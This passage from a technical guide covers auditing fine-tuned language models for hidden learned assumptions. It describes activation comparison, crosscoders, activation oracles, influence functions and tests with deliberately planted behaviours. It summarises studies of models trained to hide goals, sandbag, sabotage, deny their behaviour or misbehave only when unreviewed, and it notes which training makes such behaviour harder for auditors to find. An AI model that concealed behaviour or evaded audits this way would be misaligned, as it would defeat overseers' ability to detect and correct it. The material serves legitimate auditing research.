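Some evidence suggests that the adapter does more than summarise the training data. The researchers applied it to copies of the French-switching model saved at different points in its training. The hit rate stayed at 0.08 or below while the model had learned little of the behaviour, and rose above 0.50 once it reliably switched to French. The copies all came from the same training run, so a method that only summarised the data should have worked equally well on all of them.

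The method would suit an organisation that holds its own records and can train only one adapter. But it identifies what distinguishes all the training data from ordinary prompts. In the maintenance archive, the most obvious difference is that every prompt is about broken machinery, and an adapter might report only that. The distrust of Riverside is a difference among the reports themselves, so averaging over all of them could hide it. An auditor could compare the activations for Riverside's reports with those for other sites', but would need to suspect Riverside first. The planted behaviours were also far more conspicuous than a difference of a few percentage points in how often a model marks a report as urgent.

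### A questioning protocol

The evidence supports using a model's answers as suggestions for paired tests. The following steps use the maintenance department's model as an example.

1. **Prepare known cases.** List some factors that paired tests have already shown to matter, and some that have no effect, such as a site whose reports the model treats like any other. Do this before questioning begins. The model's answers about these factors will show how much to trust its answers about the rest.
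2. **Keep the questions separate.** Start a new session for every question, with the system prompt the model uses at work. Don't show the model any of its own decisions.
3. **Begin with open questions about the work.** For example, ask "Which kinds of fault report do you usually mark as routine?" and "What would make you doubt a report?" Avoid asking whether the model is biased, because accusing questions tend to produce denials. Use about 25 wordings and ask each one 20 times.
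4. **Ask about named factors.** Have the model rate each factor from −100 to +100, in ten separate sessions, and average the ratings. Include the known cases from the first step.
5. **Ask for predictions about particular cases.** Show the model two reports and ask which one it would be more likely to mark as urgent. Also ask how many out of 100 reports like a given one it would mark as urgent.
6. **Run the controls.** Put the same questions to the base model and the neutral model, and ask the fine-tuned model about AI systems in general. Somebody who doesn't know which model produced which answers should sort them into claims.
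7. **Test the claims that stand out.** Run a paired test on every claim that is clearly more common in the fine-tuned model's answers than in the neutral model's, even if most of its answers never mention it.
8. **Use an adapter only with a control.** If a suitable adapter exists, attach it to the neutral model as well, and discard claims that it makes about both. Run the paired tests on the model without the adapter, because that is the version the department uses.

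Suppose the third step produces 500 answers from each model. The fine-tuned model names Riverside as a source of doubtful reports in 40 of them, and the neutral model in 4. Riverside is a good lead, even though 92% of the fine-tuned model's answers do not mention it. If 20 claims stand out like this, the Bonferroni correction requires a *p* below 0.0025 in each paired test.

The known cases help the auditor decide how much weight to give an omission. If the model lists eight of the ten factors known to matter and none of the irrelevant ones, its omission of another factor is weak evidence that the factor has no effect. If it lists only one of the ten, an omission is very little evidence. In both cases, the auditor should not cancel a planned paired test because the model denied using a factor.

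## Looking inside the model and tracing findings to training records

Paired tests and direct questions use only a model's answers. An auditor who has the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base model can also examine their activations, which may reveal factors that nobody thought to test. The same access also lets the auditor estimate which training records led to a particular behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's online service can usually do neither, because the provider keeps the weights.

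### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. Fine-tuning changes these numbers even when the text stays the same. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the change to work out what a model had learned. They ran the same text through both models and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

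δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)

Here hⱼ is the list of activations at the middle layer for the token in position *j*. The researchers used 10,000 passages of general text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, and averaged the differences at each of the first five positions. They then turned the averages into words in two ways:

- **Patchscope.** They inserted the difference into the model's activations at the end of a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words. The model then tends to produce words related to the difference.
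- **Steering.** They added an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered an unrelated request. They made the copy as large as they could without making the answer incoherent.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning from lists of numbers. Patchscope returned words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With steering, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced an offer of a "cozy cat coffee".

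Unrelated text is enough because narrow training shifts the model's activations on almost any input. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by favouring baking on every input. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that lay along the difference with the base model's values in three fine-tuned models. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting general text. They conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data.

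They also tested whether the traces helped an AI agent based on GPT-5 describe what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With the traces and five test prompts, the agent identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 test prompts. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models with the traces and 1% without them.

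### Whether a company archive would leave a readable trace

Minder and colleagues warn that their models were unusually easy to interpret because each had trained on a single subject. To measure how much this mattered, they mixed different amounts of general text into 40,000 documents that taught a model a false fact. Adding 4,000 general passages weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, the agent's average grade was never above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the core subject without any details. Some of this decline may have occurred because the models also learned the false fact less well, especially the Llama model.

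Broad training on chat conversations left little or no trace. Adapting image-and-text models to a specialised field left weaker traces that were still partly readable.

A company's whole archive of emails and documents is probably closer to the chat data. The maintenance department's 20,000 fault reports are much more uniform, so they might well leave a trace, but probably one of words like "pump" and "inspection". As with Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter, this shared subject could hide the distrust of Riverside.

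An experiment with planted biases supports this concern. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to treat young patients more aggressively or to give Asian patients low doses. For each bias, they used 1,500 invented cases with the relevant trait and 500 without it. When they applied the same kind of activation comparison, almost none of the words it returned were related to the bias, even with no general text mixed in.

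Wang and colleagues had trained the models to give only an answer choice, and to give the normal answer when the trait was absent. The training therefore rewarded the models for distinguishing between patients rather than always leaning towards one subject. This may explain the missing trace, although the researchers did not test this. The maintenance model was trained in a similar way, to answer "urgent" or "routine" depending on the report. If comparing its activations reveals nothing about Riverside, the auditor has learned very little about whether the model treats the site's reports as less reliable.

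### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

An average mixes together everything that fine-tuning changed. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate a model's activations into individual features. Movva and colleagues used one to find recurring differences between pairs of texts, and it works in a similar way on a model's activations:

1. It takes in the activations for one token.
2. An encoder converts them into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every number is zero. Each position in the list is a feature.
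3. A decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few features that are active. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt version as accurate as possible.
4. A person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "references to surgery".

The auditor gets a list of labelled features that are active in a given text, and needs to check the labels against the organisation's own documents. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a feature with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active in hospital notes describing heart valve replacements.

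A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. It takes activations from the base model and the fine-tuned model, describes both sets with a single list of features, and rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder. If a feature contributes about equally to both models, the models share it. If it contributes much more to the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning probably created or strengthened it.

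Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because the features that both models share account for most of the activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the features for differences between the models and added a second loss:

L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − (W_ft − W_base)z_Δ‖²

Here h_ft and h_base are the two models' activations, W_ft and W_base are the two decoders, and z_Δ contains only the reserved features. The loss is low when those features alone can account for the difference between the models. The researchers also had both models answer the same kinds of prompt and added the answers to the crosscoder's training data, so that the data included more text on which the models differed. Training used about 200 million tokens.

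The researchers tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. They steered each model with the three features that differed most between it and the base model. At least one of these features controlled the learned behaviour in all ten models, whereas an earlier type of crosscoder found such a feature in six. One model had learned that cakes should bake at 450°F. When the researchers strengthened the corresponding feature in the base model, it also generated text agreeing that professional bakers recommend this temperature.

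As a control, they compared two identical copies of a model. Every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a feature contributes equally to both copies, so the method did not produce a false difference.

The researchers report a false-positive rate of 0%, but this is actually a miss rate, because they calculated it from the number of models in which they found no working feature. In most of the models, only the first of the three features had any systematic effect, so an auditor should expect to discard up to two out of three candidates. Nobody has shown that this method, or the simpler comparison, works on a model trained on a large and varied archive.

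### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer an auditor's questions about activations, with both questions and answers in plain language (*Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The oracle is a separate copy of the base model that receives the audited model's activations as part of its input, whereas an introspection adapter makes the audited model describe itself.

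The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each list of activations. Early in its processing, software adds the audited model's activations, *v*, to the oracle's own activations at that placeholder, *h*:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula scales *v* to the same overall size as *h*, so activations from different sources have a similar effect. The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples in which it had to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words just before or after the activations it received.

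Training the oracle took 10 hours on one H100 processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the equivalent of 90 hours on one H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Once trained, the oracle works with any fine-tuned version of the same base model. Training it takes far less compute than building an introspection adapter from hundreds of fine-tuned models.

In one test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name, then asked it for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the models with downloadable weights answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for models without the oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

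They also examined models trained on equal amounts of harmful advice and ordinary chat. An agent that used the oracle could typically identify the subject of the advice but nothing more. It did about as well as an agent that used Patchscope and steering.

The oracle's answers are often wrong, and it was not trained to express uncertainty, so a single answer about one site would mean very little. An auditor could instead give it activations for the name of each of the company's sites and ask whether that site's reports are reliable. If the answer is no only for Riverside, and only with activations from the fine-tuned model and not the neutral one, Riverside is worth a paired test.

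### Information a model contains and information it uses

These tools can find a feature related to race or to Riverside even if it has no effect on the model's decisions. An auditor therefore has to show separately that the information is present, that it can change a decision, and that it does so in ordinary use.

Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge notes through two general-purpose Gemma 2 models and looked for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or white. The best feature in the larger model ranked a random Black patient above a random white patient 72% of the time, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. It was active on "African American" and also on stigmatising subjects such as cocaine use, which was evidence that the models associated race with these subjects. The models had not been trained on the hospital's notes, so the association was not evidence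 about the hospital's staff.

The researchers then strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a corresponding feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations cited race as a reason.

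Steering can push a feature well beyond its normal strength, so a large effect shows only that the feature can change decisions. To test whether it did so in ordinary use, the researchers removed it. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% were Black. The share fell to 46% when they removed the feature, and to 64% when they instead told the model to avoid stereotypes.

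The results were very different for more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from a hospital note or deciding whether to give pain relief. Changing only the patient's stated race affected the models' preference for "yes" over "no" in all five combinations of task and model. But removing several race-related features at once made no difference to the racial gap in three of them and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five, though it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

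Race evidently influenced these models in ways that the selected features did not capture. An auditor who removed those features and saw no change might conclude that race had no effect on the models, even though a paired test showed that it did.

The opposite can also happen. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026), the researchers looked for internal differences that did not affect decisions. They subtracted a model's average activations for statements by novices from those for statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." The result, **e**, is a direction that represents expertise. They then measured how far the activations for a new user, **h**, lay in that direction:

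E = **h** · **e** / ‖**e**‖

Mentioning a user's race or income changed this score in some models. For example, one Gemma model gave higher scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. But when the models assessed 111 résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Steering against the expertise direction still reduced the smaller Gemma model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 24.8%.

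The paper's evidence on race and gender is weaker than its conclusions suggest. The text describes demographic differences in the expertise scores as hidden bias, but the caption to the main results reports no significant differences by race or gender. In the Llama model, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so its hiring decisions apparently depended on something else. Fuentes and Mueller found that it relied more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork.

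An internal difference that doesn't show up in a model's decisions is a good reason to repeat the paired tests after any further training, but it isn't evidence that the model is acting on an assumption. Further training can turn such a difference into biased decisions, as Tripathy and Buckmann found with mortgage applications.

### Estimating which records taught the model a habit

Once paired tests have confirmed the gap against Riverside, the company may want to know which of its 20,000 reports taught it to the model. The records might lead to one supervisor, or to an old dispute between the two departments. The most direct method would be to leave out each report in turn and retrain the model 20,000 times. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

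influence of record *z* = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here φ measures the behaviour (in this case, the size of the gap), and ∇φ describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect it. ℓ(*z*) is the model's loss on the record, so ∇ℓ(*z*) describes how training on that record changes the parameters. *H* describes how strongly the rest of the training data limits those changes. A positive score means that giving the record more weight would widen the gap. Calculating *H* exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

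Comparing activations takes less compute. The auditor first finds a direction, *v*, that represents the behaviour. The simple version, called a vector filter, measures how far each record's activations lie in that direction. A more careful version, projection difference, subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have given anyway, so a record scores highly only if it pushes the model towards the behaviour.

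*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) timed these methods on 1,000 training examples. The paper's method, also called Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula but measures the behaviour by the strength of an internal direction instead of by one particular answer. The last column of the table applies the paper's speeds to the maintenance department's reports.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for 20,000 reports |
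|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 6.5 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 6.5 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 19 minutes |

The first two figures exclude the considerable work of approximating *H*. Even so, none of these methods requires much computation for an archive of this size.

It is harder to tell whether the scores are right. Influence functions often give high scores to records that only share words or a topic with the test case. Kowal and colleagues examined a model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned privacy and identity checks. The ordinary influence function linked it to training examples on topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence picked out examples about crime and conspiracy theories. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that highly ranked examples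 are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

Repetition makes institutional assumptions particularly hard to trace. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant examples lower the accuracy of data attribution methods. Suppose 2,000 of the department's reports come from Riverside and together account for 6 points of the gap. Each report then contributes about 0.003 points, while the margin of error in the earlier paired tests was more than 2 points. No test could confirm the influence of one report, so the auditor has to work with groups of them.

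A model may also exaggerate a pattern that is weak in its records. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) concludes that such exaggeration was the main source of the bias it measured in a model trained on hospital notes. The highest-ranked records might then look unremarkable.

### Removing records and retraining

The best check on an influence estimate is to remove the highest-ranked records, retrain the model and measure the behaviour again. Removing an equal number of random records provides a control. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) applied this check in an experiment where the researchers knew the cause, because they had rewarded a small model for answering a particular prompt with a nonsense word. Removing the rewarded examples reduced their measure of the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing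 random examples had no effect.

The effects are smaller when researchers have to find the influential examples themselves. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to 45% of a set of mostly unrelated questions. They retrained it 12 times for each method of choosing a fifth of the data to remove.

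| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% |

The scores contained useful information, since removing the same amount of data had opposite effects depending on which examples the researchers chose. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples eliminated only about a ninth of the harmful answers. Every example in the data was bad advice, so the model could still learn to behave badly from the rest. An assumption that runs through a whole department's records would probably be just as hard to remove this way.

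Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between models. When they used scores from a different model to choose which examples to remove, the effect was usually smaller. Even two training runs of the same model produced scores that correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. The company should therefore calculate the scores on the model it uses.

Kowal and colleagues ran similar checks on data that was half harmful and half harmless, and Concept Influence performed best. The vector filter did well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour being measured, but sometimes failed completely when they didn't, for example when mistakes in maths problems made a model more malicious in general. They also used a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised a model's score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on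 only the safest 5%, as ranked by the vector filter, gave a score of 0.8 with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. Of the data used in these tests, this collection is the most like a company archive, though toxic messages are much easier to recognise than an unwritten belief about one site.

The maintenance department could train and compare three sets of models, each without 500 of the department's reports. The first set would be trained without the 500 reports that have the highest influence scores, and the second without a random 500. The third would be trained without 500 Riverside reports that staff had marked as routine, which a simple search can find. If the gap is no smaller in the first set than in the third, the influence scores were no more useful than the simple search.

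A smaller gap after removal would not prove that staff had misjudged Riverside's reports. Suppose staff marked 600 of Riverside's 2,000 reports as urgent, or 30%, compared with 42% at other sites. Removing 571 routine reports would raise Riverside's urgent share to 42%, and a model trained on the remaining reports would probably treat the sites more equally, even if Riverside's faults were less serious. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting influential examples with rewriting them. Rewriting would let the department keep the technical content of its reports, but it would not show whether staff had misjudged them either.

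The ranking may be most useful for choosing which reports to read. If 400 of the 500 highest-ranked reports came from one supervisor's two years in charge, the auditor could ask staff what happened in that period. The auditor could then retrain the model twice, once without that supervisor's reports and once without the same number of reports from another supervisor, to test whether the gap came mainly from one person or from the department as a whole.

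## Measuring how often an audit finds a known assumption

Suppose an auditor spends two weeks on the maintenance department's model and finds no unstated assumptions. The model may have none, or the auditor's methods may have been too weak to find them. Nobody can tell which from the audit alone, because nobody knows what assumptions the model learned.

Researchers can test the same methods on models that have a known assumption. One group trains the assumption into a copy of a model, then gives the copy to auditors without telling them what the assumption is. The method's detection rate is the share of planted assumptions that the auditors find over many copies. Including some copies with nothing planted also gives a false-alarm rate. Researchers call models with planted behaviour "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in laboratory biology.

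*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early exercise from 2025, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to get high scores by exploiting an automated grader's flaws, and to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three discovered it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the three teams' success to inspecting sparse autoencoder features, though searching the training data and probing the model with prompts also helped.

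An exercise with one model and four teams is too small to show how much the access mattered. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which prompts alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams can audit each model with a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer, whereas automated auditors can start afresh every time. One such auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025).

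### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour.

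Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. They trained half on edited answers with the confessions removed, and the other half with a stricter method that also penalised the original confessions.

An automated auditor, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right.

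| Extra tool | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with many prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with many prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Auditor dictates the first words of the answer, with many prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the auditor writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
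| Summaries from Petri, an existing automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best score is one point below that of the introspection adapter tested by Shenoy and colleagues. They reported 44% for the best existing tool that uses activations.

Automatic prompts helped because a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once. For example, chatting with the model rarely exposed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write messages as a user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how the model treated them. The auditor identified this bias in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

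How the researchers trained a behaviour into a model affected the auditor's success as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but only 22.2% with models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training. With the latter group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

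An organisation's archive mostly shows its assumptions in use and rarely states them, so the models trained on conversations are the better guide. When those models had the milder training against confessing, the auditor found about 34% of their behaviours, and tools that use activations made almost no difference on average. Fine-tuning on refusal letters that never mention job changes may have a similar effect to training against confessing, even though an organisation would not deliberately train its model to hide anything.

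### Evidence that the auditor failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. It often did, but the auditor still guessed wrong.

Sometimes the auditor barely used the tool. In two thirds of the investigations where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did so. In other cases, the tool misled the auditor. After reading Petri's summaries, the auditor asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and often pursued Petri's ideas instead of exploring. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have.

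The auditor also had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, someone who saw a "Riverside" feature in the maintenance model might conclude only that the model had learned the site's name.

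A detection rate therefore applies only to the auditor and tools that were tested together. An organisation that buys a tool with a good published score still needs to test it with its own auditors.

### Three biases planted in a clinical model

Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' gender, age and race. Their experiment comes closest to an audit for an institutional assumption, because each bias makes the model decide a case differently based on one fact about the patient.

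The researchers tested whether each model had learned its intended bias by asking it 50 exam questions about patients who had the relevant trait and 50 about patients who did not. For age and race, a model passed if it chose the biased answer at least 60% of the time for patients with the trait and at most 30% of the time for patients without it. For gender, the thresholds were 75% and 5%. Of the 603 models they produced, 163 passed, and they audited all 163.

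The main auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. The researchers told it that the model being audited answered medical questions and might or might not be biased. The auditor began with ten of the model's answers: three about patients with the trait, two about patients whose trait had been changed, and five to unrelated questions. The researchers balanced the number of correct answers across these groups so that the auditor could not find the bias from the mistakes alone. The auditor could then question the model for up to 15 turns and write new cases. Another language model graded the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5. The researchers audited each model three times.

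| Planted bias | Models audited | Biased answers whose written reasoning used the trait | Average turns spent questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (easiest to find) | 61 | 79% | 3.1 |
| Gender | 59 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Age (hardest to find) | 43 | 9% | 4.1 |

When the auditor used only questioning, its success closely followed how often a model's written reasoning revealed the bias. The rank correlation between the two was 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings of the models. This figure seems to cover all three biases together, so it may mostly reflect the large differences between race, gender and age, and may be less useful for explaining why the auditor did better with one race-biased model than another.

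The strength of a bias does not explain the ranking. A gender bias had to produce a gap of at least 70 percentage points between patients with and without the trait, compared with 30 for a race bias, but the auditor still found race more easily. Wang and colleagues trained the models only to choose answers and did not train their reasoning. The models happened to write about race when they acted on it and seldom wrote about age.

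The hardest case for this auditor might have been easy to detect with a paired test. A gap of 30 points should show up clearly in 100 pairs that differ only in the patient's age. The auditor could have written such pairs. Its instructions encouraged it to use most of its budget, but it stopped after about four turns on average.

Giving the auditor access to the model's activations helped with race but not always with age. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the average grade for age by 0.21. In one case, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the auditor spent the whole investigation on the theory that the model linked bipolar disorder to lithium. It never tested age, and the auditor's grade for that model fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

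These results probably overstate how well the auditor would do in a real audit, even though it did poorly on age. The auditor started with examples of biased answers, which a real auditor would have to find. The planted gaps were also far larger than the average of 3.4 points that Arcuschin and colleagues measured for unverbalised factors in ordinary models. The experiment gives no false-alarm rate because all 163 models were biased, and AuditBench has the same limitation.

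### How the planting method changes the result

The same habit can be easy or hard to find depending on how researchers train it. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often. An activation oracle led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. When they trained new models on the planted models' answers, the new models picked up the habit at about the same strength, but the oracle led to the right answer only 16.3% of the time.

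One of the seven methods worked the habit into the data for a normal stage of the model's development, instead of adding separate training afterwards. This is more like an assumption spread through an archive, and the oracle succeeded only 10.8% of the time. Mixing the planted examples with an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, the oracle did clearly worse in two, clearly better in two and about the same in four. Diluting the planted examples therefore doesn't necessarily make a test more realistic.

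Careless training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted habit. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that existing models with planted habits follow instructions less well than their base models and have less coherent preferences. Some produce broken reasoning or repeat their training data without being asked. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model trained to answer "yes" or "no" about buying a car wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision.

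An audit of such a model can give a detection rate that is too low, because questioning will fail if the model can no longer explain anything, or too high, because strange answers may reveal that somebody has tampered with it. The model an organisation actually uses may have neither problem. Wang and colleagues found that tools for reading activations revealed more about some habits in less damaged models, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

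They recommend direct preference optimisation over training a model to imitate the biased answers. For the age bias, models trained by imitation kept 74% of the base model's accuracy on medical questions, and models trained on preferences kept 88%. A further repair is to shrink the changes that training made:

W = W₀ + q(W_planted − W₀)

Here W₀ is the base model's weights, W_planted is the planted model's weights, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. In one age-biased model, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong but moved the model's other abilities closer to the base model's.

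An organisation's test copies should resemble the model it uses at work, including any damage caused by ordinary fine-tuning. If it trained that model by imitation, it should train the copies the same way.

### How real assumptions differ from planted ones

Researchers usually plant one strong habit with consistent examples, but a habit like the distrust of Riverside is weak and inconsistent. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

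An organisation also has many assumptions, whereas a planted test counts one correct guess as success. If a model had absorbed 20 assumptions and an auditor had a 60% chance of finding each, the audit would miss eight on average, probably including the ones that are hardest to notice.

Some assumptions combine several facts, such as when staff distrust a site only at weekends and only for one type of machine. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder such combinations are to recover. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, using hidden rules. An automated auditor saw ten decisions and tried to predict 90 more. When the models had not learned to explain their decisions, the auditor was right 92–97% of the time, depending on its tools, for rules that used one fact and 57–61% for rules that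 used four. Guessing would give about 50%.

Explanations helped the auditor only if they were true. When the researchers trained the models to explain their rules correctly, an auditor that read the explanations averaged 81.8%. When they trained the models to cite irrelevant facts, it averaged 73.1%, slightly below the 75.0% it reached without reading them. The auditor could not choose which cases to see. A paired test of each fact would have been a much better way to find the rule.

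Real assumptions may also be partly correct. If Riverside does exaggerate some faults, an auditor may see the pattern and dismiss it as good judgement. Wang and colleagues built some of this ambiguity into their training data by making the biased answer medically correct in half of the cases with the trait. The model could have learned medicine and ignored the trait if that answer had always been correct, and it would have lost too much medical accuracy if the answer had always been wrong.

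For all these reasons, a detection rate measured with planted assumptions is probably too optimistic for real ones.

### What a clean result is worth

To interpret an audit, an organisation needs the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate, made before the audit, of how likely the assumption is. Suppose that, after policy capturing and interviews with staff, the maintenance department thinks there is a 30% chance that its model marks down reports from outside contractors. In tests with planted assumptions, its auditors reported such an assumption in 60% of the copies that had it and 10% of the copies that did not. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 departments in the same position.

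| | Auditors report the assumption | Auditors do not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption present | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Assumption absent | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 750 clean results, 120 are wrong, so a clean result leaves a 16% chance that the assumption is present. Of the 250 finds, 180 are right, so a find raises the chance to 72%. If *p* is the starting probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the general formulas are:

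P(present | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P(present | found) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

A clean result has roughly halved the department's estimate of the probability that the model learned the assumption. If the real detection rate is only 30%, because the assumption is less conspicuous than the planted ones, a clean result leaves that probability at 25%, only five points lower than before the two weeks of auditing.

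If a second audit's mistakes were independent of the first's, two clean results would lower the probability to about 8%. Repeating the same audit helps less than this, because two audits that rely on reading the model's written reasoning will probably both miss an assumption that never appears there. A second audit is more useful if it uses a different method.

The value of a find depends heavily on how likely the assumption was before the audit. If there was only a 2% chance that the model had learned the assumption, the same rates give a probability of 11% after the audit names it. A paired test can settle most such cases, because it is much less likely to confirm an effect that does not exist.

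Few published exercises have included the clean models needed to measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and the exercise included so few models that the 95% confidence intervals run from 29% to 100% for the detection rate and from 0% to 84% for the false-alarm rate.

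Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show why clean models matter. They trained five models that misbehaved only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review their answers, and five matching models without this behaviour. They then tried ten methods of eliciting the misbehaviour without those instructions. The two groups misbehaved at indistinguishable rates, so an auditor who examined only the first group could have mistaken the effect of the methods for evidence of a hidden behaviour.

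Another technique did separate the two groups. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned about 5% of each model's parameters on obvious examples of the misbehaviour, and the models that already had the hidden habit learned it faster. To use this technique, an auditor must already suspect a particular habit, and the researchers have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Planting a test assumption in a copy of the model

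The maintenance department could run its own test in seven steps. The same procedure works for a predictive model, using a table of decisions instead of written reports.

1. **Choose the assumption.** Someone outside the audit team lists habits that the department could plausibly have but apparently does not, and picks one at random. Suppose it is a distrust of reports from outside contractors. A familiar prejudice would be a poor choice, because auditors might guess it without examining the model.
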